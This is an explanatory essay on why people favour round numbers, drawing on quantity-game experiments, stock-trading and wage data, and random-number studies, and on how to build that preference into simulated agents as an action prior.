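# Round-number preference in human choice and how to model it as a prior in behavioural simulations

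## Round numbers, quantity games and action priors

Round-number preference is the tendency of people who could choose any number to choose 10, 20, 50 or 100 far more often than neighbouring numbers. For example, in a simple laboratory market, two producers sell the same good, and each decides how many units to make without knowing the other's decision. Each can choose any whole number from 8 to 32. The more they make in total, the lower the price they both receive. Economists' standard prediction is that each will make 20 units, and 20 is the most common choice, but it makes up no more than a fifth of all decisions. The other choices cluster at 15 and 25 instead of thinning out smoothly on either side of 20.

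Evans and Ganesh (2024) drew attention to these peaks in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which compares simulated producers with the students in Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel's 1963 book of experiments. Simulated producers with no preference for any number reproduced the peak at 20 but missed the other two. Evans and Ganesh concluded that real people lean toward certain numbers before they think about profit, and they built that preference into their simulation. It is not obvious whether other simulations should do the same, since people can choose the same number for reasons unrelated to its roundness.

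### Habit and focal point

A person with a rough size in mind, such as the value of a second-hand bicycle, still has to choose one of many possible numbers to express it. Converse and Dennis (2018), in *The role of “Prominent Numbers” in open numerical judgment*, conjecture that people who count in tens simplify this choice by starting from a few numbers that come to mind easily. They define these prominent numbers as the powers of ten, their doubles and their halves: 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and so on. Only two of these, 10 and 20, lie in the producers' range. Evans and Ganesh apply the term more loosely, to every multiple of 5, which gives 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Their set fits the peaks better, but they chose it after seeing the peaks. A neutral term for the peaks is clustering, which means that some numbers are chosen more often than a smooth distribution would predict, whatever the cause.

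People can favour prominent numbers even when acting alone, as when guessing the weight of a parcel, but they do seem to need a magnitude to express. In the survey behind YouGov's *Seven is the most random number*, people in Britain only had to think of a number between one and ten, with nothing to estimate and nobody to match. A third of them chose seven, and respondents tended to avoid one, two, nine and ten, three of which are prominent numbers.

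A focal point is an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too, in a situation where all of them gain from matching. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) asked how a couple who lose each other in a department store manage to meet. Neither can simply predict where the other will go, because each will go where they expect to find the other. Each therefore looks for a place so obvious that both will know it is obvious to both.

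Schelling tried puzzles of this kind, several involving numbers, on an admittedly unscientific sample. When people could win a prize only if they all wrote the same positive number, two-fifths wrote 1. When they could keep any sum of money that they all named, 12 out of 41 named $1,000,000, and only three named a sum that was not a power of ten. From a printed row of six numbers, they chose 7 slightly more often than 100. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, later found how much such answers depend on the options offered. Students at the University of East Anglia could win money by giving the same answer as a stranger. When they could choose any positive number, their most common answer was 1. When they could choose only from 10, 1, 7, 5 and 2, it was 10, although 1 was still available. From this and fifteen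 other categories, such as colours and car makers, the researchers conclude that people trying to match apply different rules of thumb to open and closed lists.

People confuse the round-number habit with focal points because the same numbers often serve for both. 10 and 100 come to mind readily, so two people trying to match may each expect the other to think of them. The vocabulary also overlaps, since Schelling named prominence as a chief characteristic of focal points. Bargaining can involve both. Schelling observed that agreed sums tend to be round, and gave the example of a car salesman whose rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 invites the buyer to ask for $7.63 off. A dislike of fiddly figures would be enough to explain that. But he also argued that a negotiator who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, while one who retreats to 49 seems ready to keep conceding. Here 50 works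 because both sides see it as a stopping point, which makes it a focal point even if people also like the number.

Experimenters can separate the two by comparing people who choose alone with people who try to match a partner. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) did this with names instead of numbers. Some students just picked an item from a list of three, while others earned $5 if they and an anonymous partner chose the same item. When the list was two little-known American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 48% of those just picking chose Tianjin, compared with 64% of those trying to match, apparently because it was the odd one out. When the presidents were Lincoln and Washington, only 22% of those trying to match chose Tianjin. The rest split almost evenly between the two presidents, so two students drawn at random would have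 failed to match about two times in three. People trying to match on a round number between 8 and 32 would face the same difficulty, because there are several and roundness alone does not single one out.

### The quantity game and its three benchmarks

In the producers' case there is a more basic reason to doubt that they are trying to match, and it lies in the payoffs. Their market is a quantity game, a game in which each player chooses an amount and the total determines everyone's payoff. The standard case is the Cournot game between producers, which takes its name from a nineteenth-century French economist. In the version that Evans and Ganesh use, the price is 2.4 − 0.04 × total output, and production costs nothing. Write *a* for a producer's own output and *R* for the total output of its rivals. Profit is output times price, *a*·(2.4 − 0.04·(*a* + *R*)), and taking out the factor 0.04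 gives

profit = 0.04·*a*·(*K* − *a* − *R*) cents, with *K* = 60.

*K* measures the size of the market: it is the total output at which the price falls to zero.

Suppose a producer knows *R*. Its profit is 0.04·*a*·(*K* − *R* − *a*) cents. The factors *a* and *K* − *R* − *a* always add up to *K* − *R*, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the best reply is *a* = (*K* − *R*)/2. Missing it by *d* units reduces profit by 0.04·*d*² cents, which is very little when *d* is small. Against a rival who makes 20, the best reply of 20 earns 16 cents, while 15 or 25 earns 15 cents, so a producer with a mild preference for 15 or 25 gives up only one cent by choosing it.

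The first benchmark is the Nash quantity, the output at which no producer gains by changing its own output alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling’s Strategy of Conflict*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction in which each player's strategy maximises that player's expected payoff, given the predicted strategies of the others. Here every producer must be making its best reply, so 2*a* = *K* − *R* for each of them. Subtracting *a* from both sides gives *a* = *K* − (*a* + *R*), the size of the market less total output. That figure is the same for every producer, so they all make equal amounts. With *n* producers, *R* = (*n* − 1)·*a*, so (*n* + 1)·*a* = *K* and the Nash quantity is *K*/(*n* + 1).

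Producers who acted as one firm would choose the total output *Q* that maximises 0.04·*Q*·(*K* − *Q*). Because *Q* and *K* − *Q* have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, at *Q* = *K*/2. Each producer's equal share of that total is the joint-profit quantity, *K*/(2*n*). Profit falls to zero when total output reaches *K*, so the zero-profit quantity is an equal share of *K*, or *K*/*n*.

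| Benchmark | Output per producer | Two producers (profit each) | Three producers (profit each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-profit quantity | *K*/(2*n*) | 15 (18 cents) | 10 (12 cents) |
| Nash quantity | *K*/(*n* + 1) | 20 (16 cents) | 15 (9 cents) |
| Zero-profit quantity | *K*/*n* | 30 (0 cents) | 20 (0 cents) |

Two producers earn more at 15 each than at 20 each, but either could earn more still by raising output alone. If one makes 15, the other does best with 22 or 23 and earns 20.24 cents, while the first earns less than 14. Schelling's players win by making the same choice, but in the quantity game a producer whose rival makes 25 does best with 17 or 18. For Myerson, the focal-point effect arises in games with several equilibria, where something in the setting or the history draws attention to one of them. A single round of the quantity game has few equilibria to choose from. If output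 is divisible, 20 each is the only one, and restricting output to whole numbers adds only the cases in which one producer makes 19 and the other 21.

Repetition complicates this because producers can hope that restraint now will bring restraint later, which gives them a reason to settle on 15 each without communicating. EconPort's *Experiments on Cournot Competition*, an online overview, cites two studies of repeated two-producer games in which choices typically fell between the joint-profit and Nash quantities. With more than two sellers, outcomes were often more competitive than the Nash prediction.

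Evans and Ganesh write that producers have no particular reason to favour 15, yet 15 is the joint-profit quantity for two producers. In the three-producer market they report a peak at 20, which is the zero-profit quantity there. Both numbers are multiples of 5, so we cannot tell from the peaks alone whether they reflect a taste for round numbers or, instead, an attempt to cooperate in the two-producer market and hard competition in the three-producer market. The peak at 25 coincides with none of the benchmarks, so it is better evidence of a preference among numbers.

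### Simulated producers and the action prior

An agent-based simulation is a computer program that represents each person or firm as a separate agent, lets the agents affect one another, and records the overall result. The market price results from the agents' choices, but the designer has to specify how each agent chooses, and that rule can determine the outcome. If two producers start at 30 units each and make the best reply to the other's previous output, they go to 15, then to 22 or 23, and converge on 20. If they instead copy whichever of them earned more in the last round, with an occasional small experiment, each producer's output gradually rises toward 30, where profit is zero. This happens because both sell at the same price, so while that price is above zero the larger producer always earns more, and the smaller one copies its output.

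Both rules are plausible. EconPort describes an experiment by Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler in which four producers chose their outputs over forty rounds. Output moved toward the Nash quantity when the producers knew demand, costs and the industry's total output. It rose toward the competitive level when they could also see each rival's output and profit.

Evans and Ganesh say economists criticise agent-based models mainly for this dependence on hand-written rules. One alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the designer gives each agent a goal, such as profit, and the agent learns by trial and error how to achieve it. The designer has fewer rules to invent, but agents that learn well settle near 20, which most people do not choose. Evans and Ganesh keep the goal and add a starting tendency, penalising the agent for departing from it.

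That starting tendency is the action prior, the probabilities with which an agent would choose each action before weighing payoffs. A uniform prior over the 25 whole numbers from 8 to 32 gives each a probability of 4%. If the prior instead makes each of the five multiples of 5 three times as likely as any other number, those five get about 8.6% each and the other twenty about 2.9% each. The prior's influence on the agent's final choices depends on the processing cost, which is the penalty for departing from the prior. At zero cost the agent maximises profit, and as the cost grows without limit the agent follows the prior. At intermediate costs, a uniform prior produces one smooth hump around the agent's best reply, with no extra peaks at 15 and 25, while an uneven prior can leave such peaks.

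Evans and Ganesh call this distribution the agent's "prior beliefs", which can mislead because an action prior is a tendency to act, not a belief about the world. A producer may know the exact size of the market and correctly predict its rival's output, yet still choose 25. The producer's expectations about its rivals enter the calculation through *R*. The prior need not involve round numbers. Evans and Ganesh mention that it can also encode a rule of thumb, an average of past decisions or a tendency to repeat actions that have worked well before.

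Evans and Ganesh use *q* for both a producer's quantity and the prior, at one point within the same example, and *K* for the number of producers. It is safer to keep *a* for output and write ρ(*a*) for the action prior. The choice probability, π(*a*), is then how likely the agent is to choose *a* after weighing payoffs, and λ is the processing cost. The prominence weight, *w*, is how many times more likely a prominent number is than an ordinary one under the prior, so *w* was 3 in the uneven prior above. The number of producers is *n*, which leaves *K* free for the size of the market.

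## Evidence that people favour round numbers

Evans and Ganesh chose the multiples of 5 after seeing the peaks, so the producers' experiment cannot by itself justify a prominence weight above 1. That requires evidence from other settings, and most of it comes from financial markets. Investors decide how many shares to trade and often at what price, they have real money at stake, and exchanges keep records of billions of trades.

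### How many shares people buy

Converse and Dennis examined 3 billion stock trades and found that trade sizes clustered at prominent numbers. The clustering was significantly stronger at sizes such as 500 and 1,000 than at neighbouring round numbers such as 400 and 600. In an article from the researchers' university (McIntire School of Commerce, *What's Next*), Dennis says a rational buyer would divide the budget by the share price. An investor with $10,000 to spend on shares at $23.70 each would get 421.9, and so should buy 421 or 422 shares. If investors did this, trade sizes would spread over all the whole numbers, because budgets and prices vary so much.

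The comparison with 400 and 600 rules out several simpler explanations. An investor who rounds 421.9 to the nearest hundred buys 400 shares, and one who starts from 580 buys 600. Rounding and the custom of dealing in lots of 100 shares both make every multiple of 100 more common, but neither explains why 500 is more common than both 400 and 600. If large trades were simply rarer than small ones, 500 would be less common than 400. Converse and Dennis separate graininess, which is how coarse a scale people answer on, from accessibility, which is how readily a number comes to mind. On a scale of hundreds, 400 and 500 are equally coarse, but 500 comes to mind more readily. A simulation that only rounds each agent's choice to the nearest 10 or 100 would reproduce the graininess but miss the extra trades at 500. Guo (2020) found a similar pattern after stock splits, when almost nobody bought 667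 shares and the most common purchases were 500 and 1,000.

Dennis had already noticed the pattern in an earlier study of trades, so the 3 billion trades are not an entirely fresh test of the idea. The size of a recorded trade also may not match the size someone chose, because one order for 1,000 shares may go through in several pieces, none of them round. Kyle, Obizhaeva and Tuzun link changes in US trading after 2001 to computer programs that split orders into tiny pieces. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe trade sizes that clustered at even levels before 2001, then changed dramatically by 2014 as the average trade shrank. Recent trade records may therefore understate how often people have a round number in mind.

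### Haste and mental load

Converse and Dennis propose that people start from a prominent number and then refine it if they are willing and able. The investor with $10,000 might think of 500 shares, notice that this costs too much, and come down to 420. Anything that cuts this refinement short should leave more people at 500.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes its policy statements in mid-afternoon, which leaves traders little time to react before the market closes. Converse and Dennis used this timing to test whether real traders favour prominent numbers more when they are hurried. They compared trades in the hour after these statements with trades 24 hours later, and found that the earlier trades clustered more at prominent numbers.

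That hour and the same hour a day later differ in other ways besides haste. Prices may move sharply, the news may leave investors less sure what a share is worth, and the mix of people trading may change. In *Trade Size Clustering in the E-mini Index Futures Markets*, Wang and Zhang studied contracts that track two American share indices. Trades clustered more at round sizes during the morning and afternoon than after hours, when prices were calmer, and daytime clustering was stronger on days with economic announcements. They take this as support for earlier findings that clustering rises with volatility. An investor who is unsure what a share is worth has little reason to work out an exact quantity, even with plenty of time to do it.

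Laboratory studies can vary time pressure while holding the news constant. In two experiments, Converse and Dennis induced some people to rush their judgments and others to take their time. In three more, they varied cognitive load, the amount of other mental work people have to do while answering. People relied more on prominent numbers when they were rushed and when the load was high. The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays small sums for short tasks, so they had less at stake than a trader and the size of the effect may not carry over to markets. These experiments are still the best evidence that haste itself matters, because the experimenters controlled the pressure.

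In a final study, Converse and Dennis found more clustering when people had to scan a wider range of plausible values. This was a correlation, so something else about such judgments, such as greater uncertainty, could be the cause. If range does matter, stock trades are a poor guide to the strength of the preference in the quantity game, because a share purchase can be anything from one share to many thousands, while a producer chooses from only 25 quantities.

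None of this explains why 1, 2 and 5 are special. Converse and Dennis have suggested that the preference comes from having two hands with five fingers each, an idea that Converse calls "100 percent speculative". They also point out that currency denominations mostly follow the same series. People who handle notes of 5, 10, 20 and 50 all their lives get used to those numbers, so the denominations could be both a cause and a product of the habit.

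### Prices in eighths and in cents

Researchers noticed round numbers in share prices long before they studied the number of shares traded. American shares used to trade in steps of an eighth of a dollar. Osborne (1962), in *Periodic Structure in the Brownian Motion of Stock Prices*, compared their prices with a random walk, a path in which each step is random. A random walk is no more likely to pause or reverse at one price than at another, but share prices stayed longer at whole dollars and tended to reverse there.

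Niederhoffer (1965), in *Clustering of Stock Prices*, traced price clustering to the orders waiting on the exchange. He examined samples of the books kept by specialists, the exchange members who handled trading in particular shares, and found that investors had placed their limit and stop orders at numbers they were used to dealing with. A limit order is an instruction to trade only at a stated price or better, and a stop order takes effect once the price reaches a stated level, so both require the investor to name a number. An investor who accepts the market price names none, but the trade may still take place at a round price because somebody else named it. A minority of traders can therefore cause clustering in prices.

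Trading in eighths was coarse, and people could have had practical reasons to make it coarser, such as shortening negotiations. In early 2001 American markets switched to steps of one cent, which Ikenberry and Weston (2008) used as a natural experiment in *Clustering in US Stock Prices after Decimalisation*. They found that prices clustered at multiples of five and ten cents, whereas all hundred possible endings from .00 to .99 should have been about equally common if investors had no favourite prices. Overall clustering was about twice what they would otherwise have expected.

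Ikenberry and Weston found that practical obstacles to trading explained some of this, as earlier researchers had argued, but far from all of it. They attribute the rest to a human bias for prominent numbers. With other factors held equal, they found no difference between the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, so the peculiarities of one exchange are an unlikely cause. Still, this is an argument by elimination. Ikenberry and Weston had no information about what investors were thinking, so their conclusion depends on how thoroughly they ruled out other explanations.

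### One cent either side

A preference for round prices also affects trading at the prices next to them. Bhattacharya, Holden and Jacobsen (2012), in *Penny Wise, Dollar Foolish*, examined all 137 million trades in 100 randomly selected American companies for each year from 2001 to 2006. They counted a trade as a purchase if the buyer had accepted a seller's standing offer, and as a sale if the seller had accepted a buyer's. Purchases were unusually common one cent below round prices and sales one cent above, and these imbalances were larger next to rounder prices.

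| Nearest round price | Purchases per sale, one cent below | Purchases per sale, one cent above |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dollar | +1.49 | −0.37 |
| Half-dollar | +0.90 | −0.36 |
| Quarter | +0.63 | −0.27 |
| Other multiple of ten cents | +0.48 | −0.25 |
| Other multiple of five cents | +0.27 | −0.18 |

The figures are changes from a baseline that Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated at about 1.18 purchases per sale. At prices ending in .99, there were between two and three purchases per sale.

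They considered three explanations. Buyers may read $6.99 as six dollars and something, and so see a bargain. Buyers may also have decided in advance to buy once the price fell to $7.00. Or sellers may be the cause, because when many of them ask for exactly $7.00, another can sell to the next buyer by asking for $6.99.

To separate these explanations, Bhattacharya and colleagues compared purchases with sales as the lowest asking price fell. When the price fell to a whole dollar, the median ratio of purchases to sales was 29 percentage points higher than when it fell to a lesser multiple of five cents. When the price fell just below a whole dollar, the corresponding difference was only 7 points. Some buyers seem to wait for whole-dollar prices, but their response once the price has passed the whole dollar is too weak to explain all the purchases at .99. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude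 that sellers undercutting one another cause most of those purchases.

So a preference for $7.00 among some people creates a peak at $6.99 among others, who may not prefer round numbers themselves. Counting choices at each number would therefore be misleading as the only measure of the preference. Producers in the quantity game have no such reason to undercut, because choosing one unit less than a rival's round quantity brings no special advantage.

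Bhattacharya and colleagues roughly estimate that traders lose a total of $813 million a year by buying just below round prices and selling just above them. The loss is spread over an enormous number of trades, so each trader may hardly notice their share. Similarly, a producer who gives up one cent of profit to make 25 units instead of 20 may hardly notice the loss.

### Which investors trade at round prices

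Most studies of prices cannot identify who made each trade. *The Allure of Round Number Prices for Individual Investors* (Bloomfield, Chin and Craig, 2025) uses records that American regulators collect from brokers, covering about 134 million transactions in 20 million accounts between July 2019 and June 2020. Whole-dollar prices made up 3.73% of transactions, compared with the 1% expected if prices were spread evenly over the hundred possible cent endings.

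Multiples of five cents as a whole showed a much smaller excess, at 21.34% of transactions against an expected 20%. Whole dollars and half-dollars account for more than all of it. Together they appear to make up 5.64% of transactions, which leaves 15.7% for the other eighteen multiples of five cents, or a little under 0.9% each, compared with the 1% expected from an even spread. Ikenberry and Weston's prices from two decades earlier had clustered at five- and ten-cent multiples generally, and it is unclear why the newer transactions do not. In both sets of prices, the preference is graded. They give little support to a prior that puts the same weight on every multiple of 5, which would make 15 and 25 as attractive as 10 and 20.

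Individuals used whole-dollar prices for about 4.2% of their transactions, and institutions for about 2.4%. Institutions have analysts and software, so the difference fits the idea that people rely on round numbers when they lack the resources to work out a better one. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two studies from Taiwan that also found more clustering among individuals. But even institutions traded at whole dollars more than twice as often as they would if their trades were spread evenly across prices.

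The pattern by age is harder to explain by limited mental resources. Investors aged 18 to 23 made about 5.4% of their transactions at whole-dollar prices. The share was lowest among those aged 66 or over, at less than 3.3%. The gap widened when Bloomfield and colleagues allowed for transaction size, account type and whether the investor was buying or selling. Other research has found that financial decisions get worse in old age, possibly because of cognitive decline. If people chose round prices because finer ones were too mentally demanding, the oldest investors should therefore have chosen them most often.

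Differences between men and women were tiny. Men traded at whole-dollar prices slightly more often than women, but slightly less often once the comparison allowed for those same features of the trade. Whole-dollar prices were less common in retirement accounts and more common in larger transactions. The last result is evidence against the idea that the habit disappears when more money is involved, although people may also handle large trades differently, for example by naming a price instead of accepting the current one.

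Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that round prices partly reflect quick, speculative trading, in which people use whatever number comes to mind. On this view, young people could work out a more precise price but do not bother. That would fit Converse and Dennis's account, in which people must be both willing and able to refine their first number. Limited resources might still explain part of the gap between individuals and institutions, but they cannot explain all of it.

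The age result also has weaknesses. Bloomfield and colleagues estimated most investors' ages from their Social Security numbers. They had only the records that regulators had requested, which over-represent frequent traders and shares under suspicion. Older investors may also rely more on advisers, in which case their trades partly reflect the advisers' choice of price. Inaccurate ages are unlikely to have created such a large gap, but differences in how people trade could have.

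Whole-dollar and half-dollar prices were also more common for expensive shares than for cheap ones. This roughly fits Converse and Dennis's finding about wide ranges, since a $500 share has more plausible prices than a $5 share.

### Round sizes as a sign of human traders

If people favour round numbers and trading programs do not, the share of round trades should fall when programs are busiest. Kim and Hansen (2026), in *The Quarter-Hour Effect*, applied this idea to futures on six cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin, traded on the Binance exchange from January 2021 to October 2024. Trading surged at regular clock times, with about 26% more trades in the first ten seconds of each quarter-hour than in the first ten seconds of an ordinary minute. They suspected that programs running on a schedule caused the surge.

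They counted a trade as round if its size, in the exchange's smallest unit, ended in one, two or three zeros. For bitcoin that unit is 0.001, so a size ending in two zeros is a multiple of 0.1 bitcoin. They left out trades too small to end in the required number of zeros, because otherwise any increase in large trades would have looked like an increase in round ones.

The share of round trades dropped at the surges, and in most comparisons it dropped further at the more conspicuous times. The share of bitcoin trades with sizes ending in at least two zeros fell by 0.04 standard deviations at the start of an ordinary minute, 0.07 at five-minute marks, 0.14 at quarter-hours and 0.20 on the hour. Kim and Hansen say this is consistent with scheduled trading programs but is not proof of them. Large institutional orders or forced sales could also reduce the share of round sizes, though they would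 have to follow the clock just as closely.

Citing this result as independent evidence that people like round numbers would be circular, because Kim and Hansen take that habit from earlier research and use it to detect programs, without knowing who placed any order. Their measure also treats 400 and 500 alike, so it cannot show a preference for prominent numbers over other round ones. It can also miss round human choices, since a customer may order a round sum in dollars that the exchange then converts into a non-round amount of bitcoin. For a simulation of a modern market, the study mainly gives a reason not to use the same prior for every agent, since some real traders are probably programs.

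### When people try to be random

People choose numbers very differently when they have no quantity to express. In 1976 the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked 558 people for a number from 0 to 9. About 28% chose 7, almost three times the 10% expected if every digit were equally likely. Leslie's *Catch-up service* describes the task as picking a random number, while *Indicators of the human origin of numbers*, Grigoriev's (2024) review of how people make up numbers, describes it as naming the first one that came to mind.

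Kubovy and Psotka found reasons to doubt that people choose 7 simply because they are fond of it, perhaps because of the seven days of the week or the seven deadly sins. When they mentioned 7 as an example of a possible answer, the share of people choosing it fell to 16.6%. People who wanted to seem spontaneous had to choose another number, because the experimenter had just suggested 7. When the range ran from 6 to 15, which also contains ten numbers, only 17% chose 7. If people were simply fond of 7, more of them should have chosen it in both cases. *A short note on number preference* argues for combining the cognitive and cultural explanations, and limits its claim of a preference for 7 to "at least" Europe and the United States.

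Small changes in wording can matter as much as the range. In a 1977 experiment that Grigoriev describes, Kubovy asked people for the first digit that came to mind, and 2.2% said 1. When he asked for the first one-digit number, 18% did, apparently because the word "one" made them think of it. Preferences also differ with age. Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014), in *Not all numbers are equal*, found that adults making up random sequences from 1 to 10 favoured small numbers, while children, most of them aged 8 to 11, favoured large ones.

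Most of this research concerns single digits, so it gives only indirect evidence about larger multiples of ten. Grigoriev reports that zero is unpopular and that people who make up longer numbers tend to use a different digit in each place, as in 752. Both habits would make people less likely to choose 100 and 500, and the first would also make them less likely to choose 20 and 50. British respondents in the YouGov survey tended to avoid 10, which fits the same pattern.

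People who estimate and people who try to be random may well think of the same numbers first. Someone guessing a parcel's weight can stop at 10 kilograms because 10 is convenient and about right, whereas someone trying to be random may reject 10 because it came to mind too easily. This difference matters for detecting invented data. Dennis has suggested that a cluster of prominent numbers might be a sign of fudging, but a forger trying to make figures look random could leave too few of them.

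### What carries over to the producers

A round-number prior therefore suits agents who have a rough amount in mind and must turn it into a specific number. It would bias choices in the wrong direction for agents who need to be unpredictable, such as players in a guessing game who win by choosing what their opponent doesn't expect. The producers in the quantity game are the first kind of agent, because each has some idea of how much to make and none gains by appearing random.

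They were also students deciding for themselves, and among investors, individuals and young people used round prices most. But their range of 8 to 32 was narrow, which would tend to weaken the preference. Only the effects of haste and mental load come from experiments. The differences by age, type of investor and range are correlations, so a designer who gives younger agents a larger *w* is assuming that age itself, rather than how young people trade, causes the difference.

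The market figures do not determine *w* either. Whole-dollar prices were nearly four times as common as the average of the other endings, but these prices come from completed trades, made after both sides had considered what they stood to gain, so the weight in the prior could be larger or smaller than four.

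## Ruling out other causes of clustering

People can have reasons for choosing 500 shares or $7.00 other than preferring the number, so even a large peak there does not prove a preference. The reason matters most when conditions change. Suppose a simulation reproduces today's peak at a wage of $10.00, and its designer uses it to predict the effect of stronger competition for workers. That effect will depend on whether employers pay $10.00 out of habit, because workers respond to it, or because they expect other employers to pay it.

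### Coordination and quicker bargaining

Sellers who want high prices but cannot openly agree on one may use a round price as a focal point for tacit collusion, each choosing it because they expect the others to. If this causes the clustering, the peak should lie at a price that benefits the sellers as a group and should move when the market changes, whereas people who simply prefer certain numbers would keep choosing them.

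In the quantity game, experimenters could separate the two explanations by enlarging the market, for example by raising *K* from 60 to 72. The joint-profit and Nash quantities would then be 18 and 24 for two producers, and 12 and 18 for three. The zero-profit quantity for three would be 24. None of these is a multiple of 5. If producers still clustered at 15, 20 and 25, the most likely reason would be a preference for those numbers. A new peak at 18 in the two-producer market would suggest cooperation.

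Wages offer a rough test outside the laboratory. *Monopsony and employer misoptimization explain why wages bunch at round numbers* (Dube, Manning and Naidu, 2025) examines a peak at $10.00 an hour in payroll records from Minnesota, Oregon and Washington for 2003 to 2007. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the surrounding wages to estimate how many people would have earned each amount without bunching at $10.00. They estimated that about one worker in a hundred earned $10.00 but would otherwise have earned a nearby wage. If employers had been colluding to hold wages down, most of these workers would have come from just above $10.00, but they came almost equally from both sides. The shortfall was about 0.6% of workers above $10.00 and 0.7% below it. Dube and colleagues made this comparison to test a different explanation, but it also counts against collusion.

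Round numbers can also save time in negotiation, as Lawrence Harris argued in 1991 to explain clustering in share prices. Two traders who consider only whole dollars have fewer offers to exchange than two who haggle over cents. On this account, clustering should disappear where nobody negotiates, but it persists on Mechanical Turk, where employers post rewards and workers accept or decline them. In more than 350,000 batches of tasks, Dube and colleagues found that the most common reward was 30 cents, followed by 5, 50, 10 and 40 cents and $1.00.

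*Coarse Wage-Setting and Behavioral Firms* (Reyes, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from the salaries of new employees in Brazil. Round salaries were widespread both in manufacturing, where employers usually post a wage, and in finance, where bargaining is more common. Bargaining may therefore add to clustering, but it cannot be the only cause. Union agreements do not explain the clustering either, since firms that had signed one hired 11.7% of all new employees but only 9.1% of those on round salaries.

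### A round price as a signal

Some eBay sellers invite buyers to offer less than the asking price. As Backus and Tadelis (2020) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, earlier researchers had noticed that negotiators who use round numbers get worse results, attributed this to psychological biases and advised people to avoid round numbers. Yet sellers, including experienced ones, use round asking prices disproportionately often.

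Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, suggest that a round price can signal that the seller will take less in return for a quick sale. Impatient sellers have reason to send this signal if it attracts buyers, while patient sellers would rather wait for a better offer. A round price should therefore bring lower offers but a better chance of selling than a price a few dollars away. If sellers merely liked round numbers and buyers inferred nothing from them, $200 and $198 would get much the same response.

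Backus and colleagues examined 10.5 million listings of collectibles, such as coins and antiques, with asking prices between $50 and $550. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Their sellers were also more likely to accept a given offer, and buyers were more likely to click on the listings in search results.

Items listed at round prices may have been worse in ways that buyers could see and the researchers could not. To address this, Backus and colleagues used British listings that also appeared on eBay's American site, which converts prices into dollars. When an item is listed at a round number of pounds, buyers in both countries see the same item, but only the British see a round price. Because the two groups behaved differently, the researchers conclude that roundness itself affects how buyers respond.

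Some sellers may send this signal without intending to. They may choose $200 because it comes to mind first and also be too busy to haggle, and buyers would soon learn to offer them less. Habit and signalling can therefore occur together. But an action prior for sellers would reproduce only the number of listings at $200. To model the signalling, the simulated buyers would also have to draw inferences from the price, which would change what a seller can expect to earn by choosing it.

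Producers can signal in this way only if the quantity game is repeated, because in a single round each chooses before seeing the other's output. Over repeated rounds, a producer who makes 15 today may be inviting the other to do the same tomorrow.

### Employers and workers' digit bias

Employers might also pay round wages because of how workers read numbers. Left-digit bias is the tendency to give too much weight to a number's first digits, so that $9.99 seems much lower than $10.00. If workers have this bias, an employer who raises pay from $9.99 to $10.00 gets a large benefit for one cent, and will choose $10.00 even with no preference for round numbers.

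Dube and colleagues measure the bias by θ, the weight that a worker puts on the wage rounded down:

perceived wage = (1 − θ) × actual wage + θ × wage rounded down.

θ ranges from 0, where workers read the wage correctly, to 1, where they ignore the cents. At 0.22, the value an earlier study found among supermarket shoppers, workers would perceive $9.99 as about $9.77 but $10.00 as $10.00. If workers misread wages this way, the extra workers at $10.00 should come mainly from just below it, and workers should be noticeably more willing to accept or keep a job once the wage reaches $10.00. A number preference among employers does not have these consequences.

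The almost equal shortfall on the two sides of $10.00 is evidence against the first explanation. To test the second, Dube and colleagues ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk. They offered 5,017 people further work classifying images of old census pages, at randomly chosen rates around 10 cents. They later offered 2,757 people a longer task at rates around $1.00. Higher pay made people more likely to accept, but acceptance did not jump at either round number. Pooling the experiments, they could rule out any θ above 0.10. That is well below the supermarket figure, and also below the estimates of 0.31 for used-car buyers and at least 0.44 for Lyft customers.

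People may perceive the pay for a small online task differently from the wage for a real job, so the researchers also examined new employees in Oregon. Those on slightly higher wages were less likely to leave within a year, but retention did not jump at $10.00. By comparing people hired by the same firm in the same quarter, the researchers could rule out a θ above 0.17. They suggest that workers attend more closely to wages than shoppers do to prices because wages make up so much of workers' income.

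Reyes examined the starting monthly salaries of 206 million people hired by private firms in Brazil between 2003 and 2017. Of these salaries, 29.5% were multiples of 10 reais and 12.1% were multiples of 100, compared with the 10% and 1% expected if final digits were evenly spread. About one firm in six had hired only at multiples of 10. If these firms were exploiting a bias among workers, they should do better than others, so Reyes compared them with firms similar in size, age, industry, location and number of people hired, among other things.

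| Outcome | Average | Difference at firms paying only round salaries |
|---|---|---|
| New employee left by the end of the following year | 35.3% | +4.1 points |
| New employee resigned by then | 11.5% | +1.2 points |
| Yearly growth in number of employees | 1.6% | −3.4 points |
| Firm had no employees left at the end of the year | 10.1% | +1.1 points |

The firms that offered round salaries did worse on every measure. Reyes argues that a firm shrewd enough to exploit workers' bias should be well run in other ways and should also gain from exploiting the bias, both of which should improve its results. He does not claim that round salaries caused the worse results, since badly run firms may both round salaries and lose staff. His argument is less convincing if a small employer can copy a profitable custom without understanding it.

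Reyes's evidence on resignations does not depend on how shrewd employers are. With left-digit bias, people earning just under a multiple of 100 reais should resign more often than those earning exactly that amount. They resigned slightly less often, at a rate of 4.8% compared with 5.1% for those on the round salary, and the rate just above the round number was also 4.8%. Reyes found the same rounding in pay changes, which firms choose separately from starting salaries. Among employees whose pay changed, 12.3% received a rise or cut that was a multiple of 10 reais, and firms that hired only at round salaries were 32 percentage points more likely to make such a change.

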